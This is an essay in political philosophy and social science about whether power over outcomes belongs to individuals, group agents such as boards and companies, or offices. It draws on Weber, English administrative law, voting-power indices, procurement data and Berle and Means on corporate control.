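The policy meets both conditions, because the insurer refuses late claims under it and would have paid this one without it. The clerk's state of mind meets only the first. Without that exact state of mind, the clerk would probably have had a slightly different one, or a colleague would have opened the file. Either way, the insurer would have refused the claim. The policy is therefore the better candidate for the cause.

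But if the clerks in an office enforce the deadline only against customers they dislike, the result depends on who opens the file, and the right explanation is in terms of individuals. Robustness therefore has to be checked case by case, and some organizations will lack it.

An individualist could look for a broader fact about individuals, such as the fact that anyone likely to open the file was disposed to apply the ninety-day rule. That fact makes a difference to the refusal, but it is hard to see how it differs from the fact that the insurer has the policy. It is not about anyone in particular, and it belongs to Lukes's fourth grade of description because stating it involves mentioning a rule of the institution.

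Something can be the better cause of an outcome without holding power, as with unemployment and crime. The argument is more useful against someone who grants that the insurer meets List and Pettit's conditions but thinks that only the staff cause the refusal. If the insurer can review and change its policy, the policy is reasonably like an intention, and that intention explains the refusal better than anything about the clerk does. If nobody ever reviews the policy, it looks less like the insurer's intention and more like a rule that people have kept following.

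### Rovane's objection

List and Pettit believe in group agents but also want to remain individualists of a kind. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List describes group agency as having "'individualistic' foundations". They also regard human beings as natural persons, who remain individual agents whatever groups they join, and they want organizations designed not to dominate their members.

The philosopher Carol Rovane thinks these commitments are incompatible. Rovane (2019) regards the usual examples of group agency as cases where a group meets the conditions for being an individual agent. For her, an agent is a point of view from which someone deliberates, and being rational means working out what is best in light of everything one thinks. Such a point of view may include thoughts from several people, or only some of one person's thoughts, so it need not match a single human body.

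Rovane's main example is the Columbia philosophy department, which had to settle the requirements for its doctoral programme. Some members wanted two foreign languages, some wanted serious training in logic, and Rovane wanted nothing beyond the dissertation. Voting on each requirement separately might have produced an incoherent list. Even a coherent list would have been hard to defend to students, because those who voted for it might have had different reasons. Rovane proposes instead that the members pool every consideration that any of them thinks relevant and work out together what follows. The department then has reasons of its own. But in such a meeting Rovane has to weigh the merits of language exams, which Rovane would ignore if deciding alone. Rovane concludes that this thinking belongs to the department and not to Rovane. If that is right, joining a group agent divides a human being,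 and List and Pettit must give up either group agents or natural persons.

This would change the account of power in two ways. A director's contribution to a decision could be an exercise of the company's power and not the director's at all. There would also be far fewer group agents, because Rovane does not offer joint deliberation as a realistic model for very large groups. A board that votes on p and q and then applies a rule would not fully qualify. Rovane's model is closer to the Manhattan Project, where Robert Oppenheimer wanted the scientists to bring their findings to meetings and work out together what the findings meant, rather than argue for conclusions they had already reached. If the oil company's geologists and engineers had met on those terms, they might well have noticed the danger of a weak valve above a fault.

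List and Pettit could reply that a thought need not belong to only one agent. When Rovane weighs a language exam, the thought can be Rovane's own and also part of how the department decides. A lawyer who works out what a client should do takes up the client's point of view and may then act on the conclusion without becoming two agents. Pettit's account of acquiescence supports this reply. We can ask members to justify or excuse what they contribute to a group, which makes sense only if the contribution is still theirs.

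List and Pettit could also point out that the three directors never need to take up the company's point of view. Each gives an opinion on p and on q, and the rule derives the company's view from those opinions. List's "individualistic" foundations would then require only that people's attitudes and actions produce everything the company does. List and Pettit can then probably keep both group agents and natural persons, but their group agents are less unified than Rovane's. The company may close a plant without its directors sharing a reason for doing so. That is a loss if one wants the company to explain itself to its workers, but the company is no less able to close the plant.

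Rovane also doubts that members can make an organization behave well simply by refusing to take part in what they think is wrong. A group can often carry on without the people who leave. Some scientists withdrew from the Manhattan Project because they objected to the atomic bomb, and the project built the bomb without them.

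## The view that power belongs to the office and not to its holder

When scientists left the Manhattan Project, it could continue without them because other people could take over their positions. Defenders of the office view start from this fact and ascribe power to positions. Their view owes most to the German sociologist Max Weber, who described how modern administration makes officials replaceable.

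### Weber on officials

In *Bureaucracy*, Weber (1921) describes the modern official as having a fixed jurisdiction. Rules set the duties of the post, the commands its holder may give and the means of coercion available. Earlier rulers gave important tasks to companions or court servants case by case, without precisely limiting their authority. In a bureaucracy, higher offices supervise lower ones, and a citizen can appeal from one to the next, but a superior may not simply take over a subordinate's business. Officials have expert training and work from written files. They also work under general rules, so they are not supposed to grant favours to particular people.

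Public money and equipment are separate from officials' private property, so an official who leaves cannot take the files or the budget. Weber saw the same development in business. According to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), an English translation of part of his main work, even managers lose ownership and take on "the formal status of an official" once firms belong to associations of investors.

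Obedience follows the same pattern. Weber held that where authority rests on law, people obey an impersonal legal order, and obey an official only within the limits that order sets. For example, a taxpayer has to pay the tax an inspector demands, but can ignore the same inspector's demand for a free lunch. According to Weber's *Politics as a Vocation*, individuals have even the right to use physical force only as far as the state permits it. Weber called all this an ideal type, as Sager and Rosser (2021) explain in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, meaning a model that real organizations match to different degrees.

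Suppose a tax inspector retires on Friday and a successor starts on Monday. The successor can now demand payment from a shop and the retired inspector no longer can, although neither has become cleverer or more forceful. Any suitable person could make the demand, but only while holding the office.

The inspector's office is not a person, and unlike List and Pettit's group agents, it has no beliefs or goals and cannot make decisions. If only agents can have power, as Abizadeh and Lukes hold, an office cannot have any. A defender of the office view must therefore reject that restriction, as do some theorists who think social structures can dominate people. Weber probably would not have rejected it, since he defined power as the chance that an actor can carry out their own will despite resistance, and thought that, strictly speaking, only individuals act. His account explains why officials gain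 and lose powers with their posts, but it does not imply that the posts themselves hold those powers.

### The minister's decision

Lawyers routinely treat powers as belonging to offices. If a US official who has been sued in an official capacity resigns, the successor automatically becomes the defendant under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The lawsuit continues even if the successor knew nothing about the dispute.

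English law can treat a decision as a minister's even if the minister knew nothing about it. During the Second World War, the government requisitioned a factory belonging to a company called Carltona. The regulations gave this power to a minister, the First Commissioner of Works, but a civil servant with the rank of assistant secretary made the decision. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the company argued that a minister who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, and that constitutionally the official's decision is the minister's own. *The grounds of challenge*, a textbook account of judicial review, treats this as the leading decision on central government.

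The official seems to stand in for the minister, as in Ludwig's proxy agency. But Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* cites a standard textbook, Wade and Forsyth's *Administrative Law*, for the view that no delegation takes place. Courts presume that officials have the authority to decide. The minister need not have authorized this assistant secretary, or even have known of them. Ludwig could answer that the authorization is general and tacit, and comes from everyone who accepts how departments work. Either way, the decision counts as the minister's because of how the two posts are related. Whether the same could hold for software that decides in an official's place is a separate question.

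An office's powers also have limits, and an act outside them is void. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. Legislation gave this power to the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to consider such cases personally. The order was therefore invalid, and the court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

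The junior minister therefore had no legal power to detain Adams. But the guards kept Adams locked up because they believed the order was valid, and a judgment 47 years later could not undo the detention.

### What people accept

If the order worked because the guards accepted it, an individualist can argue that perhaps an office is only a standing pattern in what people accept, which is roughly how Ludwig analyses status roles. The new tax inspector can demand payment because shopkeepers, bank clerks and bailiffs treat whoever holds the post as entitled to do so. On this view, the power is the inspector's own, though other people's attitudes make it possible. Similarly, whoever has the key to a door can open it, but we ascribe this ability to the person, not the key.

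This seems right about what offices consist of, since there would be no tax inspectors if nobody treated anyone as one. But the pattern does not depend on any particular people. If one bank clerk stops honouring inspectors' demands, the bank will give the work to another, much as the insurer kept its ninety-day rule through several changes of staff. One inspector's acts also bind the next. A demand the retired inspector sent on Thursday is still in force on Monday, and the successor can enforce or withdraw it. An individualist can say that one person's power ended and another's very similar power began, but must then explain why the second person inherits the first one's unfinished business. On the office view, the two people have exercised a single continuing power in turn.

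Individualists have a better argument, which is that officials have discretion. The rules of an office usually leave its holder to choose among several permitted actions. One inspector may give a struggling shop six months to pay, while another with the same powers sends in the bailiffs. Abizadeh's test depends on what the holder of a power wants, so we can apply it to the inspector but not to the office, which has no wishes. Defenders of the office view can still say that offices determine which choices are open to a person. But they should probably concede that the person makes the choice, and that this is a large part of what we mean by having power over the shop.

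### Experts and their masters

Weber himself saw that officials could gain more power than their offices formally give them. In *Economy and Society*, he compared a political master who faces trained officials to a dilettante who faces experts, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or a whole people. Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom, but Prussian officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. The officials thus had power over what happened to the serfs, even though the king had the right to command them.

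Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, describes similar cases in the United States. Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, wanted his department to take over the nation's forest reserves from the Department of the Interior. Joseph Cannon, who soon became Speaker of the House and one of the country's most powerful politicians, denounced the plan in Congress. But Pinchot won over much of the press and built a coalition that included women's clubs, the Sierra Club and western ranchers, and in 1905 Congress approved the transfer. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the act did not provide for. In 1906 Harvey Wiley, who ran the same department's chemistry bureau, won a national food and drug law after a twenty-year campaign backed by more than a hundred organizations.

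Carpenter uses the term *bureaucratic autonomy* for cases where officials act as they wish and politicians defer to them, although the politicians would have preferred something else. To gain this autonomy, an agency needs a reputation for doing what no one else can, and support from groups too varied to belong to one party or class. Legal powers are not enough. The Department of the Interior distributed billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, and from 1902 it had more than $100 million to spend at its discretion on developing dry land. Yet Carpenter thinks it was perhaps the politically weakest agency of its time.

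It is less obvious whether this power belonged to the agencies or to the people who ran them. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) presents Carpenter's history as a story of inventive bureau chiefs, which fits the individualist view, while Carpenter puts more weight on the reputations of organizations. Pinchot's later career partly supports both readings. When President Taft dismissed Pinchot in 1910, he lost the power to set grazing fees, and the Forest Service kept running the forests under a new chief. But Pinchot kept his talent for politics and later became governor of Pennsylvania.

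Other political scientists doubt that agencies escape politicians' control. Samuel Kernell, for example, thought that Congress was behind the Post Office's closure of many small post offices and used the department to hide its support. *State building through reputation building*, adambrown.info's notes on an article by Carpenter, reports this as a rival explanation. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) observe in *Learning from Oversight* that some scholars assume officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, while others assume that oversight is enough to stop them.

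The Federal Trade Commission is a useful test because many people in the late 1970s regarded it as a runaway agency. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), point out that Congress would hold few hearings on an agency it neglected, but also few on an agency that already did what Congress wanted. Budgets, appointments and the threat of an investigation could be enough to keep an agency in line. Weingast and Moran therefore looked at the cases the commission brought between 1964 and 1976. They measured senators' support for consumer activism with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobbying group. The commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, one of the newer consumer laws, when the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it had higher ratings.

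Only two of the subcommittee's members stayed on after the 1976 election. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell from 46 to 38. By 1979 Congress was punishing the commission for policies that the old subcommittee had encouraged. If Weingast and Moran are right, much of the power over the commission lay with a few senators. Their seats on the subcommittee gave them this power, but how they used it depended on who they were.

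Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained how Congress might control agencies without watching them closely. It can rely on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from constituents and interest groups who notice an agency doing something Congress would not want. But this works only if Congress can act on the complaints. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, measured how hearings affect improper payments, such as Medicare payments for services that patients did not need. Both parties want fewer of these. After a hearing, the agency's rate of improper payments fell by only about a tenth of the annual drop that the White House budget office has called a success. The average rate among audited programmes rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021.

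This is evidence that Congress has weak control, but not that officials are powerful. Officials presumably want fewer mistaken payments too, and they can't do much about missing records or fraudulent applicants. Perhaps nobody has the power to lower the rate by much.

### Sixteen million purchases

It is hard to separate a person's effects from an organization's in the history of a single agency, since Pinchot, for example, ran only the Forest Service. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) separated the two in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, using data on 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies from 2011 to 2016. To buy something, a school or hospital works with a procurement officer, who may be on its own staff or at an outside agency. Their task is to pay the lowest possible price while following the rules. On average, each officer worked with about five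 organizations, and each organization with about five officers.

If a school pays less for the same chalk after it changes officers, and the new officer's other clients also pay little, the officer is probably the reason. To compare like with like, Best and colleagues sorted the goods into narrow categories by the wording of the contracts. They then estimated the equation

p = Xβ + α + ψ + γ + ε.

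Here p is the logarithm of the unit price, and Xβ is the part that depends on things like the item, the quantity and the month. The officer's effect is α and the organization's is ψ. γ is an average for each set of officers and organizations that such switches connect, and ε is whatever remains. When an organization switched from an officer in the most expensive quarter of officers to one in the cheapest quarter, its prices fell by 18% on average. Switches in the other direction raised prices by a similar amount.

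Best and colleagues attribute 21% of the variation in prices to officers, 26% to organizations and 39% to the two together. These figures compare standard deviations, which do not add up as shares of a whole do. Researchers more often compare variances, the squares of standard deviations, which give much smaller shares from the same estimates.

| | Standard deviation of effect | As a share of the standard deviation of log prices (1.280) | As a share of the variance of log prices |
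|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 0.263 | 21% | 4% |
| Organizations | 0.338 | 26% | 7% |
| Both together | 0.489 | 38% | 15% |

The joint share of the variance, 39%, is larger than 4% plus 7% because officers who get low prices tend to work with organizations that also get low prices. The results also depend on the statistical method, and a 2018 draft by Best and colleagues put the joint share at 60%.

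Organizations matter somewhat more than officers on either measure, but the officers' share is larger than it would be if they merely carried out rules. One officer buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov excluded a firm because its application did not state the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid a price within 10% of the maximum. The effect of changes to the rules also depended on which officers applied them. For part of each year, winning bidders who offered certain foreign-made goods received only 85% of their bid if someone else had offered Russian-made ones. This policy saved about 12% when the least effective quarter of officers applied it, and less than 1% when the most effective quarter did.

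But effectiveness is only a proxy for power. Suppose two officers could attract equally many bidders, but one does not bother to. The lazy officer pays higher prices without having less power. An officer who steers contracts to a friend at high prices would also count as ineffective, although doing so may take considerable power. Best and colleagues suspect that corruption is not the main source of the differences, but their measure does not distinguish it from incompetence. Measuring power would require knowing how prices would have changed if the officers had wanted something different.

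The study also leaves out whatever all the officers have in common. They can all get bidders excluded because the same federal rules give their post a part in reviewing applications. A power that every officer has cannot explain why some pay more than others, so these figures would not show it even if no officer could buy anything without it. The organizations' 26% doesn't measure this shared power either. It reflects differences between individual schools or hospitals, and some of those differences may be due to who runs them.

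## Whether an organization's power can be worked out from its members' powers

The Russian purchasing data separate officers from organizations only through the prices they paid, which are a rough guide to power. Voting bodies allow a more direct test because their rules are explicit. One can list every way a vote could go and count how often each member's vote would change the outcome. If an organization's power is only the power of its members, it should be possible to calculate the organization's power from these counts.

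### Coleman's measure

The sociologist James Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, proposed a way of counting that became widely known after the paper's publication in 1971. Suppose n members each vote yes or no on a proposal, which gives 2ⁿ possible patterns of votes. The members who vote yes form a coalition, and the coalition wins if the rule lets it pass the proposal. If w coalitions win, the body's *power to act* is

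A = w / 2ⁿ.

A board of three has eight possible coalitions, including the empty one. Under majority rule, four of them win (the three pairs and the whole board), so A is 4/8. Under unanimity, only the whole board wins, so A is 1/8.

Coleman measured the power of individual members too. Dennis Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting rule*, explains both of these measures through the idea of a swing. A member has a swing when a coalition wins with that member and would lose without them. If member i has ηᵢ swings, then

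- the *power to prevent action* is Pᵢ = ηᵢ / w, the share of winning coalitions that the member could defeat by leaving
- the *power to initiate action* is Iᵢ = ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − w), the share of losing coalitions that the member could turn into winning ones by joining.

Under majority rule, each of the three directors has two swings, one with each colleague, but under unanimity each has only one. A body can also have a rule that lets any member act alone. Leech's examples are a fire alarm, which any one person can set off, and a stream, which any of the farmers beside it can pollute.

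| Votes needed, out of three | Body's power to act | Each member's power to prevent | Each member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7/8 | 1/7 | 1 |
| Two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three | 1/8 | 1 | 1/7 |

When the board moves from majority rule to unanimity, each director's power to block doubles and the board's power to act falls to a quarter of what it was. The board's power is therefore not the sum of its directors' blocking powers. The directors' powers to initiate action fall along with the board's power to act, but they don't add up to it. For the farmers, the powers to initiate add up to 3, but an organization's power to act is a probability and can't be greater than 1.

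The United Nations Security Council is an extreme case. It originally had eleven members, and a resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If one ignores abstentions, only 57 of the 2,048 possible patterns of votes would pass a resolution, or 2.8%. Coleman concluded that these rules nearly immobilized the Council, and that enlarging it reduced its power further. With fifteen members and a threshold of nine votes, 848 of 32,768 patterns would pass a resolution, or 2.6%. Yet each permanent member has the greatest possible power to prevent action.

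Although addition fails, there is another way to get from the members to the body. Leech points out that P × A = I × (1 − A) for every member, because both sides equal the member's swings divided by 2ⁿ. It follows that

A = I / (P + I).

For a director under unanimity this gives (1/7) / (8/7) = 1/8, the correct value. So one can calculate the whole board's power to act from two facts about a single director, as long as that director has at least one swing. But this works only because both facts already depend on the voting rule. How often a director's vote would be decisive depends on how many votes it takes to win.

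*The Coleman–Shapley index* (2019) proposes a measure of members' power that does add up to the organization's power to act. Three equal directors would each have 1/6 under majority rule and 1/24 under unanimity. The individualist can add these figures to get the board's power, but they come from dividing that power among the directors, so one again needs to know first which coalitions win.

It is also doubtful that A measures everything we mean by an organization's power. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) compares a nine-member body that needs all nine votes with one that needs five. Power is spread equally among the members of both, but the second approves proposals much more readily, a difference the paper calls "decisiveness". Coleman's formula gives 1/512 for the first and 1/2 for the second. A board that needs unanimity will seldom decide to close a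 plant, but if it does, the managers may carry out the closure just as they would for any other board.

### Shareholders with 49, 48 and 3 per cent

A member's share of the votes can also be a poor guide to the member's power. Suppose three shareholders have 49, 48 and 3 per cent of the votes in a company. On a question that needs a simple majority, any two of them can win together and none can win alone. The same coalitions would win if each shareholder had one vote, so the shareholder with 3 per cent has as much voting power as the one with 49.

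An order to the directors to keep a plant open needs three quarters of the votes under the model articles. The two large shareholders can give the order together, and either can block it. The small shareholder has no swings, and the shareholders' power to act falls from 1/2 to 1/4, even though nobody has bought or sold a share.

Marc Brodie's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (2011) gives a similar example, in which three players have 50, 49 and 1 votes and it takes 51 to win. The player with 50 votes is in every winning coalition and so has a veto. The other two have equal power, although one has 49 times as many votes.

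These calculations treat every pattern of votes as equally likely. The assumption reflects each member's right to vote either way and isolates the power that comes from the rule. Leech does not mean that people vote at random. As *Voting in the European Union* notes, some coalitions are in reality more likely than others. If the two large shareholders are sisters who always vote together, the small one will never decide anything, but if the sisters always vote against each other, the small one will decide every question that needs a simple majority. Coleman thought that analysing the rules helped to predict behaviour but was not enough on its own.

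### Whether the rule is a fact about individuals

An individualist can reply that adding up the members' powers is not a fair test. In Ludwig's example, people together can move a bench that none of them could move alone, and no further agent is involved. The test should be whether facts about people determine the result, and here they seem to. If we know how each shareholder is disposed to vote and what the voting rule is, we can work out every number above.

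Ludwig would say that the rule is itself a fact about individuals, because a rule exists only because people accept it. But many of the people who accept it are not members of the company. If one board needs a majority and another needs unanimity, part of the difference is that judges, lenders and registrars would treat a two-to-one vote as valid in the first case and not in the second. So even if the rule reduces to facts about individuals, one cannot work out the organization's power from facts about its members alone.

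That is a problem for the claim that an organization's power is just its members' power described differently, but it may not refute the claim. The individualist can treat outsiders' acceptance as a condition of the members' power, just as a boss's power to fire people depends on others accepting it. The rule would then help explain the directors' power without having any power itself. Defenders of the group-agent view need to show that the company reaches judgements of its own, not only that a rule affects the result.

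### Moen's objection to group agents

Their best case was a board that votes separately on p (the plant will go on losing money) and q (nobody will buy it). A accepts both, B only p, and C only q. Both pass by majority, so the company closes the plant, although B and C would each keep it open. But B can prevent this by voting against p, since only A would then support p and the company would reject it. C could do the same by voting against q.

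Lars Moen, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, bases an objection to group agency on this possibility. In *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), he argues that what the members care about, rather than the procedure, determines the outcome. His argument applies to the plant as follows.

| | B and C care most about the company accepting the premise they believe | B and C care most about keeping the plant open |
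|---|---|---|
| The board votes on p and q | Closes | Stays open |
| The board votes on closing, and the company adopts reasons to match | Closes | Stays open |

If Moen is right, two companies with the same directors make different decisions only if the directors fail to adapt their votes to the rule. Adapting seems natural in the right-hand column. The lower left-hand result is harder to believe, because B would have to vote to shut a plant that B wants to keep, just so the company would accept that it was losing money.

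Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, adds that somebody has to decide what the board votes on. If B chairs the meeting and puts only the closure to a vote, the plant stays open without anyone having to lie. Moen also appeals to Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, every procedure that does not make one person a dictator can be manipulated. Moen concludes that we can explain what groups do through their members' strategies, and that talk of group agents is at best a useful fiction.

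For B's strategy to work, B must know how the board will turn its votes into a decision, and must care more about the plant than about giving an honest opinion on p. Moen also assumes that the directors know how many of their colleagues support each proposition. B does not need this knowledge here, because a vote against p can never make closure more likely. But if the company's policy were to close the plant when exactly one of p and q was true, B would need to know how the vote on q would go before deciding how to vote on p.

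Defenders of group agents can draw several answers from these conditions. B may have to defend the vote on p to a lender who has seen the accounts, or may value a reputation for honesty among the other directors. List and Pettit hope that groups can encourage honest voting by approving of members who say what they think. Moen replies that this works only if members know one another's real opinions and disapprove of dishonest votes, which they may not disapprove of when most of them like the result.

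A better answer is that large organizations often don't let the same people vote on everything. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* (2019) describes a group in which one set of experts decides whether p is true and another decides whether q follows from p. Both sets answer yes, so the group concludes that q is true, although every expert rejects q. Moen treats this as a very special case, but divisions of labour like it are common. An accountant who forecasts a plant's losses may have no say over the search for a buyer and may not know what the company will do with the forecast. People in this position have little opportunity to vote strategically.

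Moen also objects that strategic voting can make a group believe things that all its members know to be false. In one example, the three members of a political party all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, so they vote against the scientific claim to keep the party's position consistent, and the party rejects it. Moen argues that we cannot understand this by treating the party as an agent that forms beliefs from evidence, and have to look at the members instead.

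People also deny inconvenient facts, as Moen recognizes, but unlike groups, they do not contain smaller agents who deliberately misinform them. Outsiders may still be able to make sense of the party as an agent, since a rival party could predict quite well that it will keep denying the science as long as it opposes the policy. The objection is more damaging for groups whose majorities shift from one question to the next, since what they claim to believe may then follow no pattern that outsiders could use.

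Moen's argument therefore seems to hold for a small board whose members all know the rule and care mainly about the result. The company's decision just matches what most of its directors want, so there is little reason to attribute a judgement of its own to the company. The argument is much less persuasive for an organization that assembles its conclusions from the honest work of people who never meet.

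### Real but redundant

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) criticizes List and Pettit without supposing that anyone votes dishonestly. List and Pettit observe that a group agent must often believe what few of its members believe, and they infer that facts about the group are not easily reducible to facts about the members. The paper calls this inference invalid because the group's belief could still depend in a simple way on some weaker attitude the members have towards the same proposition.

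For example, B and C may personally think the plant should stay open, but accept closure as the company's position once the board has voted on p and q. They defend it to the press and plan the redundancies. If a company believes something whenever enough of its directors accept it in this way, one can work out the company's beliefs from the directors' attitudes. List and Pettit could answer that B and C accept the closure only because the procedure led to it, so the procedure still explains the company's belief. This is a fair point about how the belief arose, but the paper's claim is about what the belief consists in.

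As the paper's title suggests, one can accept this criticism and still believe in group agents. A redundant realist thinks that they exist but that facts about individuals are enough to account for them. Physicists can work out the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but the gas still has a temperature, which no single molecule has. Similarly, a company could have the power to close a plant even if one could work out that power from facts about people. The calculation would show that the company's power isn't mysterious, but not that it belongs to the directors.

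### The professor and the students

If groups can have powers that their members lack, it may seem that even unorganized collections of people have them. Political philosophers have argued about this in connection with domination. Pettit and other "republican" theorists hold that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person is too kind to use it. Keith Dowding, in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* (2011), objected that for anything a person might do, some coalition of others could always stop it. If such coalitions dominate people, then everyone is always dominated, and it makes no sense to complain about domination.

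The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the debate with a professor facing a class. The students could drive the professor out of the room if they all chose to. List and Pettit answer that the students do not dominate the professor, because they are not a group agent and are not organized to act together even if they all dislike the professor. It would be different if the students had agreed to chase the professor off campus after one more surprise quiz.

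Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit cannot consistently give this answer. Pettit relies on citizens to keep their government in check by being ready to vote, protest and, as a last resort, rebel. Citizens are not a group agent either. If they have power over the government, then people can have power together without being a group agent, and the students may have it too.

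Simpson imagines three masters and a slave, where any two masters could overpower the slave but none could do so alone. In one version, the first master is ready to attack and the other two refuse to help. In the other, all three are benevolent. Simpson argues that the slave is unfree in both, because a sensible slave would stay on good terms with the masters in either case.

These masters resemble three directors under majority rule. When the first master is ready to attack, each of the others has a swing, because either could bring about the attack by joining. When all three are benevolent, no one has a swing, because one master's change of mind would not bring about an attack. Simpson discusses a test of Kolodny's that captures this difference by holding everyone else's will fixed and checking whether one person's decision would be enough. By that test, no single master has power over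 the slave in the second version, but Simpson argues that the three may still have it together.

Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, propose a stricter condition for such joint power. The members of a group must be people who would coordinate if each of them cared enough about the aim, not just people who could. Suppose it would take twenty of the professor's thirty students to force the professor out, and the university would expel anyone who tried with fewer. Every student might long to be rid of the professor and still remain seated, because none of them expects nineteen others to stand up. Caring more would not help, since a lone protest would still fail. The students therefore lack the ability to force the professor out, although nothing physically prevents them from acting together.

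Lovett contrasts such merely possible teams with *latent teams*, whose members have already worked out how to coordinate or are just about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a homeless person who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The diners have made no agreement, but each can expect the staff and the other diners to help remove the visitor. Citizens can be in a similar position towards a government if they can expect one another to turn out against it when it abuses its power. Ingham and Lovett think that citizens of a well-ordered republic can expect this of one another, unlike most random collections of people.

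Ingham and Lovett's test deals with the professor better than with the three masters. Three people who know one another could probably arrange an attack easily if they all wanted to, so they pass the test and have the power jointly, which seems right. The test makes joint power fairly common among small groups of acquaintances, but doesn't give every crowd such power.

The test also helps with the oil company's spill. Its geologists and engineers each knew of only half the danger. Unless caring more about preventing the spill would have led them to share what they knew, they did not have the power to prevent it, even jointly. Whether the company had that power depends on whether its procedures would have brought the two reports together if it had given safety a higher priority.

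### What organization adds to a crowd

Organization can thus give people an ability they would not otherwise have, even jointly. Directors can vote without trusting one another, whereas the students need that trust before any of them will stand up. Because the rule combines the directors' votes, two who have never spoken can close a plant for different reasons. Their decision binds the third director, who voted against it, and managers who did not vote at all. The board can use the same procedure at its next meeting, but a crowd that wants something new has to assemble and persuade everyone again.

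But organization can also reduce power. If three neighbours can block a road whenever two of them agree, and they then form a committee that acts only unanimously, their power to act falls from 1/2 to 1/8. Coleman noticed the same effect in larger bodies, where coalitions can raise or lower the body's power to act depending on how restrictive the coalitions' own rules are.

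## What the separation of ownership and control shows about who runs a company

Counting votes shows which shareholders could win if they all voted, but most shareholders of a large company own too little of it to bother voting. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that this had allowed professional managers who owned very little stock to take control of many of the largest companies in the United States from the shareholders.

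### Who could choose the board in 1929

Berle and Means examined who could choose the directors of each of the 200 largest US corporations outside finance. An owner with more than half the votes could do so alone, and an owner with far fewer often could too, because small shareholders either did not vote or signed proxy forms that let someone else vote for them. Berle and Means treated about 20% of the stock as the minimum for control. If nobody had that much, they usually classed the company as controlled by its management, which sent out the proxy forms.

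They made a separate class for companies that someone controlled through a legal device, such as a special class of voting shares or a pyramid. Suppose a family owns just over half of company A, which owns just over half of company B, which owns just over half of company C. The family then controls C, although it has put up only about an eighth of C's capital.

| Who controlled the company | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their assets |
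|---|---|---|
| An owner with nearly all the stock | 6% | 4% |
| An owner with a majority | 5% | 2% |
| Someone using a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| An owner with a large minority | 23% | 14% |
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Nobody (in receivership) | 1% | negligible |

The 88 companies in the management class held more than half of the assets, so dispersed ownership was most common among the very largest companies. Mizruchi (2004) recounts in *Berle and Means revisited* that Berle and Means worried about a small group of managers who could build or destroy communities without answering to shareholders or the public.

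Berle and Means also worried about the corporation itself, which they thought might one day replace the state as the main form of social organization. Tsuk (2005) argues in *From Pluralism to Individualism* that this was the book's real subject, and that Berle and Means wanted corporations to use their power in trust for the community. Later legal scholars, who saw the company as a nexus of contracts, reread the book as a study of how shareholders can control managers.

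The figures do not strongly support either reading. They show that in 88 companies no shareholder could choose the board, but this does not prove that managers could do as they liked, since lenders or competitors might have left them little choice. An individualist can accept everything in the table, because even if managers did have that freedom, the power belonged to people, though not the ones company law would suggest.

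### Hidden owners

The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin doubted that managers had taken control. In *Corporate Ownership and Control* (1974), he pointed out that Berle and Means lacked good information about who owned many of the companies they classed as management-controlled, and had only presumed that managers controlled them. A family can spread its shares among relatives, trusts, foundations and holding companies, so that no single name on the shareholder list stands out. Zeitlin thought the only way to find out who controlled a company was to study its particular owners, creditors and directors, since a 10% stake might be enough for control in one company but not in another where a rival owned 15%.

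Zeitlin also argued that managers have to pursue profit whoever owns the company. Some of the evidence that Mizruchi reviews fits this. Robert Larner compared large companies with and without a controlling owner and found negligible differences in profit. David James and Michael Soref studied dismissals of chief executives among the 500 largest US manufacturers in 1965. The best predictor of dismissal was how far profits had fallen in the previous year, and whether the company had a controlling owner made no significant difference.

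Equal profits are weak evidence about motives, as Mizruchi notes, since different kinds of company may face different obstacles. The dismissals are better evidence about power. If a chief executive loses the job after a bad year even though the company has no large shareholder, someone else can force the executive out. It could be the directors, or lenders and investors who put pressure on the directors. Companies did not become much less dependent on outside finance in the three decades after 1925, and from 1966 they became more dependent on it.

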